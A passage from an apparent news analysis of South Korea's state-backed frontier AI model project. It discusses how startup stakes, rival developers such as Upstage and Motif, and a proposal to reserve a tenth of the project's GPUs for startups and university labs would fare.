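Owning shares would matter less for most small partners. A startup that invested 50 billion won in a company with 9.4 trillion won of capital would own about 0.5% of it and have almost no influence over its decisions. It could do better by negotiating a paid contract and the right to use the model. Startups that build services on other companies' models could benefit without joining if the winner released an open-weight model or sold access cheaply.

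Rival model developers such as Upstage and Motif have more to fear, because a frontier company with public money could offer engineers higher pay and undercut their prices. They might protect themselves by joining it, but their most valuable engineers could then spend several years building another company's model. A contract that returned the engineers after an agreed period and let the startups use what they had learned would reduce the damage.

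Critics of the wider AI budget want the state to reserve some computing power for smaller users. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University said the government should publish its GPU distribution rules early and set some GPUs aside for startups and university laboratories. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads the National AI Research Lab, asked officials not to neglect young researchers while trying to catch up with the leaders.

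Reserving a tenth of the frontier project's chips would free 1,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, with nearly four times the computing power that a contest finalist has now. The lead developer's 90-day training run would then take 100 days. That is a small delay for a large benefit to other developers, but the ministry would have to announce the reservation before companies bid. Otherwise, private shareholders would learn only after investing that their company could not use all the chips it had counted on.
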